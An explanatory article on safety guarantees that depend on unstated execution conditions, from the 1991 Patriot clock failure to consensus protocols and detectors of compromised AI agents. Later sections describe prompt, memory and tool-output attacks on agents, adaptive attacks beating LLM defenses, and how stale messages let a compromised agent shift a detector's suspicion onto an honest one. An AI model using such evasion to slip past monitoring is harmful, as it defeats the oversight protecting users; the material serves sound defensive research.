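# Safety defenses whose guarantees depend on hidden assumptions about how a system runs

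## Guarantees and the conditions they depend on

A safety defense is a mechanism that prevents or limits harm caused by a computer system, such as an encryption scheme or a filter on a chatbot's answers. Its designers usually support it with a proof or test results, which hold only under particular conditions, for example that messages arrive within a time limit or that conversations stay short. Often nobody writes these conditions down. If one of them fails once the system is in use, protection can drop sharply even though every part of the defense works as designed.

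### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a mobile unit of radar and interceptor missiles, was assigned to protect the air base there but never fired at the Scud. In its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

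To track a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will be at the next radar pulse and processes only the returns from a limited area around that point, called the "range gate". The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since startup as a whole number, and the software multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has infinitely many digits in binary, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software truncated the number. Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value of 0.1 was too small by one part in 2^20, or about 0.0001%.

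That comes to roughly 0.0034 seconds of error for each hour since the last restart. GAO tabulated the effect:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The figures in the last column imply a missile moving at about two kilometers per second. According to officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, the system loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%. Israeli recordings had shown a 20% shift after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

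Skeel noticed that the clock error alone should not have disrupted tracking, which depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since startup. If both clock readings carry the same 0.0001% error, so does the difference between them, and an error of that size is harmless. The old code had been safe because it converted every time with the same proportional error. Skeel traced the problem to an upgrade. Programmers adapting the 20-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion, but had not called it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software could then subtract a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

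The other assumption was that a Patriot would run for only a few hours at a time. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions. US commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the evidence of drift came from Israel, on February 11. Army officials told GAO that they had thought the Israeli experience was atypical and had assumed that other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

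Officials corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they also warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours was too long. They had not calculated a limit from the Israeli data, though the calculation was simple, and they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

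The clock error explains why the battery did not engage, but a correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Terms

A *guarantee* is a claim, supported by a proof or test results, that a defense prevents or limits a stated harm. An *execution condition* is a fact about how, where, when or for how long a system runs, such as message delay, numerical precision or the hours since the last restart. *Nominal conditions* are the execution conditions under which someone proved or tested the defense. The closest equivalent in GAO's account of the Patriot is the design expectation that the system would run for a few hours at each site.

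A guarantee that rests on an assumption rules out the harm only when the assumption holds. In *Assumptions weaken properties* (2026), Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter Computer Things, explains that each added assumption weakens the claim, because a system that always has a property also has it when the assumption holds, but the reverse does not follow. In his example, a program that reads data files has been verified only on plain English characters, so it can be correct as verified and still fail on a file in Japanese. An unconditional guarantee fails only if someone built the system incorrectly, but a conditional one can also fail because its assumption is false.

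Wayne points out that some properties are impossible to guarantee without assumptions. No sorting program, for instance, can promise a sorted list if someone knocks the computer over partway through. Other properties take more effort to guarantee than they are worth, such as protection against cosmic rays for software that only runs on the ground. But someone has to check the assumptions, separately from the code. The programming language Rust, for example, guarantees that a program handles memory safely, provided that the sections its programmer has marked "unsafe" are in fact safe. The Rust compiler cannot confirm that those sections are safe, so a programmer who wants to check them needs a second tool.

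A *hidden assumption* is a condition that a guarantee needs but that is either unstated or stated where the people relying on the guarantee will not see it. The Patriot's run-length limit comes close to the second kind. Officials knew that accuracy decayed with time, but the wording the crews had gave no figure for the limit. Assumptions can also start out in the open and disappear later. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a web page from the policy research institute RAND introducing a book by James Dewar, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

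Dewar introduced the term *load-bearing assumption* in his book *Assumption-Based Planning*, for the assumptions on which the success of a plan most heavily rests. An earlier RAND study of the same title for the US Army (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) had instead used the word "important", for an assumption whose negation would lead to significant changes in an organization's operations or plans. For a defense, a load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would void or materially weaken the guarantee.

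Dewar distinguishes this from vulnerability, meaning how likely events are to overturn an assumption, and bases a planning procedure on the two. A dinner for two depends on the other person turning up. That assumption is fairly solid for a spouse's birthday and shaky for a first date, but the dinner depends on it equally in both cases. The Army's mistake was about vulnerability. By mid-February officials had confirmed that long running times degraded targeting, but they misjudged how likely such running times were.

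The *operating envelope* of a defense is the range of execution conditions over which someone has shown its guarantee to hold. Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a similar term, the operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". A designer can declare such a domain without testing the system, whereas establishing an operating envelope takes evidence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes one way to get that evidence, which is to run a system at and beyond the edges of its intended conditions and measure how performance degrades. It warns that covering the edges completely is difficult. The Army also conducted an endurance test on the Patriot after the failure at Dhahran.

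Many newer defenses protect *agents*, language models that take actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or a payment service. Several agents that exchange messages to complete a task form a *multi-agent system*. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for such coordinated groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came from a meeting of researchers, developers and government institutes, warns that errors can spread and compound as agents interact, and that testing before deployment is a poor predictor of how agents behave once they are running.

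### A simple model of failure rates

Let f(c) be the rate at which a defense fails under execution condition c. A test measures f at the nominal condition. Deployment brings a mixture of conditions, so the failure rate in use is an average, in which each condition counts in proportion to p(c), the share of runs where it occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over all c of p(c) × f(c)

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A defense fails in 2% of runs under nominal conditions and in 40% of runs under some other condition, and that other condition turns up in one run out of ten. Then the overall rate is

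0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.018 + 0.040 = 0.058

or 5.8%, nearly three times what the test reported. The unusual tenth of runs produces more than two thirds of all the failures. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, since a million further runs at the nominal condition only pin down the 2% more exactly.

A similar gap occurs in ordinary software. Reliability engineers draw their tests from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs study of a large industrial system, reports that the reliability measured in beta testing differed from what the engineers expected, and attributes this to a difference between the profile they had tested to and the one in beta use. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation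 gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. This gap has several sources, including models that can tell a test from real use, so unmeasured execution conditions would account for only part of it.

An obvious remedy is to make the test resemble deployment. The Singapore Consensus calls for outside evaluators to test agents in dynamic environments that mirror real operating conditions. A test that closely resembles deployment estimates the 5.8%. That may well be the right number for accidents, provided that the harms are similar in size and the mixture of conditions doesn't change. Even then, rare conditions need deliberate attention. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) states that a description of the population under study has to include infrequent and exceptional cases as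 well as common ones.

An attacker who can choose the condition will choose the bad one every time, so the relevant failure rate is the largest f(c) within the attacker's reach, which is 40%, rather than the average weighted by p(c). Suppose the bad condition arises naturally in only one run out of a thousand. The overall rate is then 2.04%, which most evaluators would struggle to distinguish from 2%, but the attacker still succeeds 40% of the time. With five independent attempts, the attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success under the bad condition, compared with about 10% under the nominal one.

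Attackers have more control over some conditions than others. A user decides how long to talk to a chatbot, and someone who controls part of a network can hold messages back. But the US Army controlled how long a Patriot system ran between restarts, and the bad condition at Dhahran arose in ordinary operation. An evaluator therefore needs to know not only the failure rate under each condition, but also how often the condition occurs unprompted and who can bring it about.

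### Assumptions about execution and assumptions about the attacker

The model holds the attacker's skill fixed and varies the conditions. A defense can also fail because of a wrong assumption about the attacker. It may withstand the attacks its developers tried but fail against someone more capable, better informed or more persistent, even when the system runs in exactly the same way.

Such failures are common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 recent defenses for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the particular defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Testing against fixed sets of known attacks had made the defenses look far stronger than they were.

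Assumptions about how a system runs are easy to confuse with assumptions about how strong the attacker is, because when either kind is wrong, a defense can do well in testing and badly in use. To tell them apart, evaluators can repeat the same attack while changing only one execution condition, such as the delay on messages. If protection falls, the guarantee depended on that condition. They can also keep the conditions fixed and test a stronger attacker, in which case a fall in protection shows that the guarantee depended on the original attacker's weakness.

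These two problems need different fixes. Recruiting better attackers won't reveal that a guarantee expires after 20 hours if every test begins with a fresh restart. Testing many delays and running times reveals little about how a defense handles a skilled opponent if every run replays the same attacks. Both problems can occur in one incident, because it takes skill to recognize that delaying a message would disable a defense, and the delay changes how the system runs. The guarantee then needs both a limit on what the attacker can do to the network and evidence that the defense holds up to that limit.

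## Consensus protocols and late messages

Banks, cloud databases and many other services keep copies of their data on several computers so that they keep working when one computer fails. These computers must process the same requests in the same order. A *consensus protocol* is a set of rules by which machines agree on a value, such as the next request to process, even if some of them are faulty. A faulty machine may stop, which is a crash fault, or behave arbitrarily, which is a *Byzantine fault*. A bug, corrupted memory or an intruder can cause a Byzantine fault, and the machine may then send different messages to different machines. An honest machine is one that follows the protocol.

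Consensus protocols guarantee *safety*, meaning that no two honest machines ever decide differently, and *liveness*, meaning that every honest machine eventually decides. Machines could easily achieve safety alone by never deciding, or liveness alone by each picking its own value immediately. Designers state both guarantees for a system of n machines of which at most f are faulty. But the largest f a protocol can tolerate depends on how late messages can be, and this condition is easier to overlook than the number of faults.

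### Three timing models

In a *synchronous* system, every message arrives within a known time limit, usually written Δ. A machine that has heard nothing from another by the deadline can conclude that the other one is faulty. In an *asynchronous* system, every message arrives eventually, but with no limit on the delay, so a machine that has heard nothing cannot tell whether the other one is faulty or its message is late.

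Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one machine might crash. This is because there is no way to tell a crashed machine from a slow one. The result holds even if no machine behaves maliciously and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

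Their proof constructs a run in which the machines never decide. A state of the system is "open" if it can still lead to either outcome, 0 or 1.

1. Some starting state is open. Suppose instead that the machines' initial values always settled the outcome. Changing those values one machine at a time would, at some point, flip the outcome from 0 to 1. But if the machine whose value changed had crashed at the start, the others could not have noticed the change, so they would have reached the same outcome both times.
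2. From any open state, the network can deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system in an open state. Otherwise the outcome would hang on a single step by one machine. If that machine stopped at that moment, the others would have to decide without knowing which way the step had gone.
3. The network can therefore go from one open state to the next forever, delivering the oldest message to each machine in turn. No machine crashes in this run and every message arrives, yet nobody decides.

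The theorem does not rule out protocols that make random choices and reach a decision with probability 1, or protocols for systems with some limit on delay. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer defined such systems in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). In one version of a *partially synchronous* system, delays are unlimited up to some moment and stay within Δ afterwards, but the machines cannot detect when that moment comes. In another, a limit always holds but the protocol's designer does not know its value.

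*Granular Synchrony* (2024) describes partial synchrony as the most widely adopted timing model in practice. Roughgarden's *Foundations of Blockchains* (2021) describes the usual goal as a protocol that is always safe and becomes live once the network settles down. With such a protocol, an outage stops the service for a while but does not make its records disagree.

### Why partial synchrony requires n > 3f

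Faulty machines may never reply, so an honest machine that waited for more than n − f replies could wait forever. It therefore has to act once it has n − f of them. A set of machines large enough to settle a decision is called a *quorum*, and here a quorum has n − f members.

Honest machines vote for only one value. If any two quorums share at least one honest machine, they cannot support different decisions. Two sets of n − f machines, drawn from n, have at least this many members in common:

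(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

Up to f of those may be faulty, so the designer needs n − 2f > f, or n > 3f, to be sure that at least one is honest.

Changing how votes are counted can't get around this bound. Dwork and colleagues prove it by dividing the machines into three groups. In the simplest case there are three machines, P, Q and R, one of which may be faulty. P starts with 0 and R starts with 1. Q is malicious, and the network delays all messages between P and R. Q behaves toward P as if it had started with 0, and toward R as if it had started with 1. P can't tell whether R has crashed, so it has to decide without R and chooses 0. R chooses 1 for the same reason. Digital signatures don't help, because Q doesn't need to forge any messages.

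### Seven machines and a missed deadline

Synchronous protocols can tolerate more faults than partially synchronous ones. With digital signatures, a single broadcast can survive any number of malicious machines. *Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains that keeping a shared record that can be proved correct to outsiders requires an honest majority (n > 2f). With seven machines, a synchronous protocol can therefore tolerate three faults, while a partially synchronous one can tolerate only two.

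To see what the extra fault costs, consider a simplified synchronous protocol in which machines A to G choose between 0 and 1. Each machine signs a vote, sends it to all the others and forwards every vote it receives. After the deadline, it decides on a value if it holds votes for that value from four machines and has not caught any of them voting for both. Two sets of four out of seven share at least one machine, so two conflicting decisions would require somebody to vote twice. Forwarding exposes the double vote, provided that the forwarded copies arrive in time. (A real protocol needs more steps, for instance to deal with votes that an attacker releases at the last moment.)

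Now suppose that only G is malicious. A, B and C vote for 0, while D, E and F vote for 1, and a network fault delays all messages between those two groups. G sends a vote for 0 to the first group and a vote for 1 to the second. Each group counts four votes and detects no conflict, because the evidence against G arrives after the deadline. A, B and C therefore decide on 0, while D, E and F decide on 1. The protocol was designed to withstand three malicious machines, but here it fails with one, even though the six honest machines followed it exactly.

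More malicious machines need less help from the network:

| Malicious machines | Honest machines that must be late to break safety | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough | – |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

An honest machine is "late" if it is cut off from the other honest machines until after the deadline. Once at least one machine is malicious, each late machine counts against the fault budget as much as another malicious one would. An attacker who controls one machine and can slow a few network links can therefore do as much damage as an attacker who controls four machines.

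Dwork and colleagues reject solving the problem by counting every machine that misses the deadline as faulty, because if Δ is too small, all the machines could soon count as faulty. The safety guarantee does not cover the decisions of faulty machines, so it would still hold but would no longer cover any machine's decisions.

A larger Δ helps, but it is hard to know how large it should be. In *XFT*, Liu, Viotti and colleagues (2015) measured round trips between six Amazon data centers for three months, using the cheapest machines, which probably had the most variable delays. Between Virginia and California, the average round trip took 88 milliseconds and the longest took 166 seconds. Between any two centers, 99.99% of round trips took less than 2.5 seconds, so the researchers set Δ to half of that. The remaining 0.01% of three months comes to about 13 minutes. A Δ long enough to cover the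 worst delays would have made every timeout last more than a minute.

One of the two main repairs is to use a partially synchronous protocol and accept a lower fault limit of two. Each quorum then has five members, and any two quorums share at least three machines. At most two of those can be faulty, so at least one is not. Late messages can stall the seven machines but cannot make the non-faulty ones reach different decisions.

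The other is to keep the higher limit but explicitly count late machines against it. *Synchronous, with a Chance of Partition Tolerance* (Guo, Pass and Shi, 2019) studies synchronous protocols in which honest machines may temporarily go offline. *Hamster* (2024) gives the resulting requirement as n ≥ 2(f + s) + 1, where s is the number of late machines. For seven machines, f + s can be at most three, which agrees with the table. But a protocol has to be designed to tolerate late machines. Liu and colleagues give an example with five machines, one malicious and one late, in which the classic synchronous protocol with signatures may fail even though the other three are honest and on time. Their protocol, XPaxos, stays safe in that case. They argue that its assumption is reasonable where an attacker would find it hard to corrupt machines and disrupt the network at the same time.

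### Leases and disagreeing clocks

Using clocks can also introduce timing assumptions. Many databases send all reads and writes through an elected leader. If a network fault cuts the leader off, the other machines elect a new one, but the old leader may not find out immediately and may keep answering requests with outdated data. To prevent this, the leader can either check with a majority of the machines before every read, which is slow, or hold a *lease*, a period during which no other leader may make changes.

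Suppose a lease runs until 12:00:10 and the old leader's clock is two seconds slow. At 12:00:10 a new leader takes over and records that an employee has lost access to a building. For two more seconds the old leader treats its lease as valid, and a door that checks access with the old leader will still open for that employee. Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases while disrupting their networks and clocks, looks for outdated reads like this.

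Leaders change often in a large service. Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025), in *LeaseGuard*, report that MongoDB's cloud service runs about 200,000 groups of replicas and that half of them hold an election each week. They also found that user reports of lease errors in two widely used programs were still open, one since 2016 and the other since 2024. They blame the errors on earlier descriptions of leases, which they say were too vague to implement correctly.

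Their repair relies on clocks that report an interval containing the true time, rather than a single reading. A machine treats a lease as expired only if its latest possible start time plus its length is earlier than the earliest possible current time. On the Amazon servers they used, the average clock error was below 50 microseconds. Safety still depends on the intervals being correct, but this assumption is now explicit and engineers can monitor it. Designers accept it because leases are faster. In the paper's tests, replacing majority checks with leases raised throughput from about 1,000 to about 10,000 writes per second.

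### Safe protocols that almost stop

Partially synchronous protocols remain safe however late messages are. Their liveness guarantee, though, promises only that a decision will come eventually, once the network is timely, and sets no minimum speed. Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured how slow "eventually" could be. They tested four existing systems, PBFT, Q/U, HQ and Zyzzyva, along with their own, Aardvark. The table gives requests processed per second:

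| System | No faults | One faulty client | Leader delays messages by 1 ms | Leader delays messages by 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | 5,041 | 1,097 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | 27,776 | Crash |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 | – | – |
| HQ | 7,629 | Could not test | – | – |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 38,542 | 37,903 |

The faulty client exploited the way PBFT and Zyzzyva authenticate requests. Clients attach a separate short code for each server, which is much faster than using a digital signature. But a client can then send a request whose code is valid for the leader and invalid for everyone else. The leader passes the request on, the other servers cannot verify it, and the system falls back on a slow recovery procedure. Both systems should have slowed down and continued, but PBFT kept replacing its leader and Zyzzyva's recovery code was incomplete. The zeros therefore partly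 reflect unfinished prototypes, although Clement and colleagues argue that such complicated, rarely used procedures are easy to get wrong. Q/U fell to zero without any faulty client, when 20 correct clients sent conflicting requests.

The results for a slow leader are harder to attribute to the code. PBFT replaces a leader only when progress nearly stops, and a delay of one millisecond is far too short to trigger a replacement. By adding this delay, a malicious leader could cut throughput by 92% while meeting every deadline and remaining leader. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) similarly criticizes protocols that are formally correct but make progress extremely slowly under attack.

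Aardvark gave up several optimizations to avoid this:

- Clients sign their requests, so all servers reach the same verdict on each one. Without signatures, Aardvark would have processed 57,405 requests per second instead of 38,667.
- Servers replace the leader regularly and demand rising throughput from whoever holds the position. This cost less than 3% of peak throughput.
- Each pair of servers has its own network connection, so a faulty server cannot crowd out the others' messages. In exchange, the designers lost the ability to send one message to all servers at once.

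Aardvark's peak throughput was about 41% below Zyzzyva's. A client that flooded the servers with traffic reduced Aardvark to 7,873 requests per second. Its performance guarantee assumes that messages between correct servers arrive promptly.

The faster designs may well be the better choice for an internal system whose faults are accidental and rare. Zyzzyva processed 70% more requests than Aardvark when nothing went wrong, which is the usual case. Even if its throughput fell to zero whenever a faulty client was active, its average would remain higher unless such clients were active more than 41% of the time. That average matters little where clients can be malicious, because one of them can keep an attack going indefinitely. The measurements also used requests that did nothing, and the advantage shrinks when requests involve real work. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request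 takes 100 microseconds to execute, doubling PBFT's agreement overhead would reduce overall throughput by only about 12%.

### Agreement among language models

Groups of AI agents may also have to agree on a decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether they could in a simple game. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposed a number, gave a short justification to all the others, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

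Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without malicious agents succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of 4 agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. For the larger model, mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones running the larger model, and even one made the success rate collapse. Most failures were failures of liveness, in which the agents ran out of rounds, and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. But the researchers tried only one malicious strategy, and the malicious agents could not send different numbers to different agents, which is how G split the seven machines.

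The experiments used the synchronous model. Every agent received all the others' messages in each round, so late messages cannot explain the failures. Consensus theorems show that a suitable protocol exists and assume that honest machines follow it exactly. The failures more likely occurred because these agents had no such protocol, only a prompt asking them to work toward agreement.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, support that explanation. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and added a classical filter. Before an agent sees the proposals, ordinary code removes the B highest and B lowest, where B is the number of malicious agents. With two malicious agents, well within the theoretical limit, the filter raised agreement from one of ten runs to all ten. The test favored the filter because the malicious agents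 pushed toward the extremes, which the filter removes. They acknowledge that an attacker who proposed more moderate numbers could get past it.

Some other methods assume a weaker attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that CP-WBFT, for example, selects answers by each agent's stated confidence, which works only if malicious agents report their confidence honestly.

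Anand and Pappas also ran their agents in synchronous rounds, with negligible message delay. Without those rounds, a late proposal could reach some agents in time and others too late, so the filter would process a different list for each agent.

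## Detecting compromised agents when agents do not run in rounds

A filter that discards extreme proposals limits the harm a malicious agent can do without identifying the agent. Other defenses try to find the compromised agent and isolate it. An attacker can compromise an agent by planting instructions in its prompt, false entries in its memory or misleading text in its tools' output. The agent's messages may then mislead other agents that the attacker has not tampered with. Researchers have reported good results for detectors that look for this spread, but have mostly tested them on agents that take turns in rounds.

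### How graph-based detectors work

A graph-based detector represents a multi-agent system as a network, with agents as nodes and message channels as edges. The pattern of edges, meaning which agents can send messages to which others, is the system's *topology*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced a detector of this kind. It runs at the end of each round of messages:

1. A text-embedding model converts each agent's messages, from this round and earlier ones, into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The messages along each edge get a vector too.
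2. A *graph neural network* (GNN) updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that send it messages. It does this several times, and each pass is called a layer. After two layers, an agent's vector also reflects its neighbors' neighbors.
3. A classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing edges of the suspicious agents before the next round.

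If h_i is the vector of agent i and e_ij the vector of the messages between agents i and j, one layer computes

new h_i = combine(h_i, aggregate of (h_j, e_ij) over all agents j that send to i)

Wang and colleagues trained the network on runs of GPT-4o-mini agents with known attackers. After three rounds, a tool attack on a chain of these agents left 37% of them misbehaving without G-Safeguard and 3% with it. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same type of attack did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies tested.

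Because labeled attacks are hard to collect, *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal runs. The detector describes each agent by three vectors: the agent's own, the average of its neighbors' and the average over the whole system. To imitate compromised agents, the researchers added random noise to some of the vectors, and the detector learned to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. In use, it scores each agent by how little it resembles the others and flags the three agents with the highest scores. Every system in the main tests had exactly three attackers, so the detector always flagged the right number. With one attacker it would flag at least two healthy agents, and with five it would miss at least two attackers.

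### Rounds and task queues

In G-Safeguard's model of a multi-agent system, agent i writes this reply in round t:

R_i(t) = M_i(P_i, Q, all R_j(t) from agents j that send to i)

M_i is the agent's language model, P_i its instructions and Q the user's question. Each agent acts only after the agents that send it messages have finished. Some systems use the replies from round t − 1 instead. In both cases, every incoming message has the same known age.

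Many newer systems have no rounds and give each agent a queue of tasks. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, write the rule for such systems as

R_i(t) = M_i(P_i, τ_i(t), all m_j(t′) from agents j that send to i, with t′ < t)

Here τ_i(t) is the agent's current task and m_j(t′) is a message agent j sent at time t′. An agent runs only if it has a task waiting and the work that task depends on is complete. When it finishes, it can add tasks to its neighbors' queues. Because t′ only has to be earlier than t, a message can be any age, as in the asynchronous systems of the previous section. One agent may act five times while another does nothing. There is also no obvious moment to run the detector, and a harmful message can pass through several agents between two checks.

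An invented example shows how this can mislead a detector. Three agents advise a company on how many units of a spare part to order. Agent A reads notices from suppliers and passes its figure to B and C. An attacker controls C and wants the order to stay at 20. A simple detector scores each agent by the average difference between its latest figure and those of the other two, then flags the agent with the highest score. This applies BlindGuard's idea to single numbers.

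All three agents start with a figure of 20. Then a supplier cancels a delivery, and the right figure becomes 80. If the agents run in rounds, A updates its figure, then B reads A's message and updates its own. If they use task queues, B may still be working on an earlier task when the detector runs, so its latest figure is out of date.

| | A | B | C (compromised) | Agent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
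| Latest figures, in rounds | 80 | 80 | 20 | |
| Scores | 30 | 30 | 60 | C |
| Latest figures, with task queues | 80 | 20 | 20 | |
| Scores | 60 | 30 | 30 | A |

C behaves the same way in both cases, but one stale message shifts suspicion from C to A, the only agent with the right figure. If the system cuts A's outgoing messages before B has read the update, B will stay at 20 as well. If C can send tasks to B, the attacker may even be able to cause the delay by keeping B busy.

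Real detectors are less crude, with vectors that contain hundreds of numbers. G-Safeguard also takes in each agent's earlier messages, which could help it tell an agent that is merely behind from a compromised one. But it was trained only on runs in which no agent was behind, so it could not have learned the difference.

### An earlier result on graph neural networks

*Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild* (Solodova, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in robot swarms and sensor networks. Each device computes the vector for its own node and exchanges vectors with its neighbors. A node's third layer should use its neighbors' second-layer vectors. If the devices update at their own pace, it may use a first-layer vector instead, and the devices together compute something different from the trained network.

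The researchers simulated this on five tasks. In one, ten agents each read a single pixel from an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 and had to work out together which digit it was. GAT, a standard type of GNN, had an average error of 15% when its nodes updated in step, and lost 50 percentage points of accuracy when they did not. Another, GCN, had an error of 30% and lost 37 points. On all five tasks, both did worse without synchronized updates. These losses are rough estimates, since they come from one trained copy of each network and ten test examples per task.

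Solodova and colleagues also proved that two classes of GNN are robust. Both define the final vectors as the solution of an equation, and the nodes can approach that solution in any order.

- *Fixed-point networks* qualify if each update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two possible states by at least a constant factor. Suppose two nodes each keep setting their value to half the other's plus 1. Both values approach 2, even if the nodes use old values, because each update halves the distance to 2 of whatever value it used. IGNN is a network of this class.
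- *Optimization-based networks* look for the vectors that minimize a function. They qualify if that function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one node and its neighbors, and if the nodes move downhill in small enough steps. Solodova and colleagues' own design, the energy GNN, belongs to this class.

In their tests, networks of both classes lost less than 0.1%. The proofs still need a limit on delay, meaning that for some number B, every node updates at least once in every B time steps and never uses a value B or more steps old.

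Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that GNN-based detectors fail when agents do not run in rounds, but it only partly applies. G-Safeguard collects the agents' messages before running its GNN, so the layers still run in order. BlindGuard combines neighbors' vectors only once. In these detectors, the problem is stale messages from the agents, which a more robust GNN would not fix. In the spare-parts example, it would still reach the same wrong verdict about A.

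### How much detection falls

Xu and colleagues measured the loss while introducing a competing detector, AcMAS. They ran the same agent roles, communication graphs and attacks with rounds and with task queues, and varied the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40%. All the agents in the main comparison ran on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. There were five attack scenarios:

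- misleading text in the prompt, written to look harmless, on commonsense questions (CSQA)
- the same attack on school mathematics problems (GSM8K)
- manipulated tool results (InjecAgent)
- false entries in agents' memories, from an existing benchmark (PoisonRAG)
- false memory entries on questions that take several steps to answer (HotPotQA)

Their main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged agents that really are compromised, and recall is the share of compromised agents that the detector flags:

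F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector flags four agents, three of them correctly, and misses two other compromised agents, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The table shows averages across the five scenarios. PREM and TAM are general-purpose detectors of unusual nodes in a network.

| Detector | F1, rounds | F1, task queues | Healthy agents flagged, rounds | Healthy agents flagged, task queues |
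|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |
| PREM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 46% | 56% |
| TAM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 58% | 70% |

With task queues, G-Safeguard flagged 51% of the compromised agents and 48% of the healthy ones, so its flags were almost useless. Its scores were somewhat more informative, and a different cutoff might recover part of the loss. A randomly chosen compromised agent scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 65% of the time (a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC), down from 92% when agents ran in rounds. BlindGuard's AUC fell from 80% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

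The paper's abstract reports a larger drop in F1 for graph-based detectors, 0.34, from 0.72 in rounds to 0.38 with task queues. But the first number appears to be G-Safeguard's alone, while the second matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. When each detector is compared with itself, G-Safeguard's F1 fell by 0.28 and BlindGuard's by 0.23.

The standard deviations for these two detectors are around 0.3 in both modes, about as large as the drops. But all four older detectors did worse with task queues in every scenario, and G-Safeguard's drop was between 0.27 and 0.29 each time. Such uniform drops suggest that the spread comes mostly from something the scenarios share, such as the varying number of attackers, rather than from chance.

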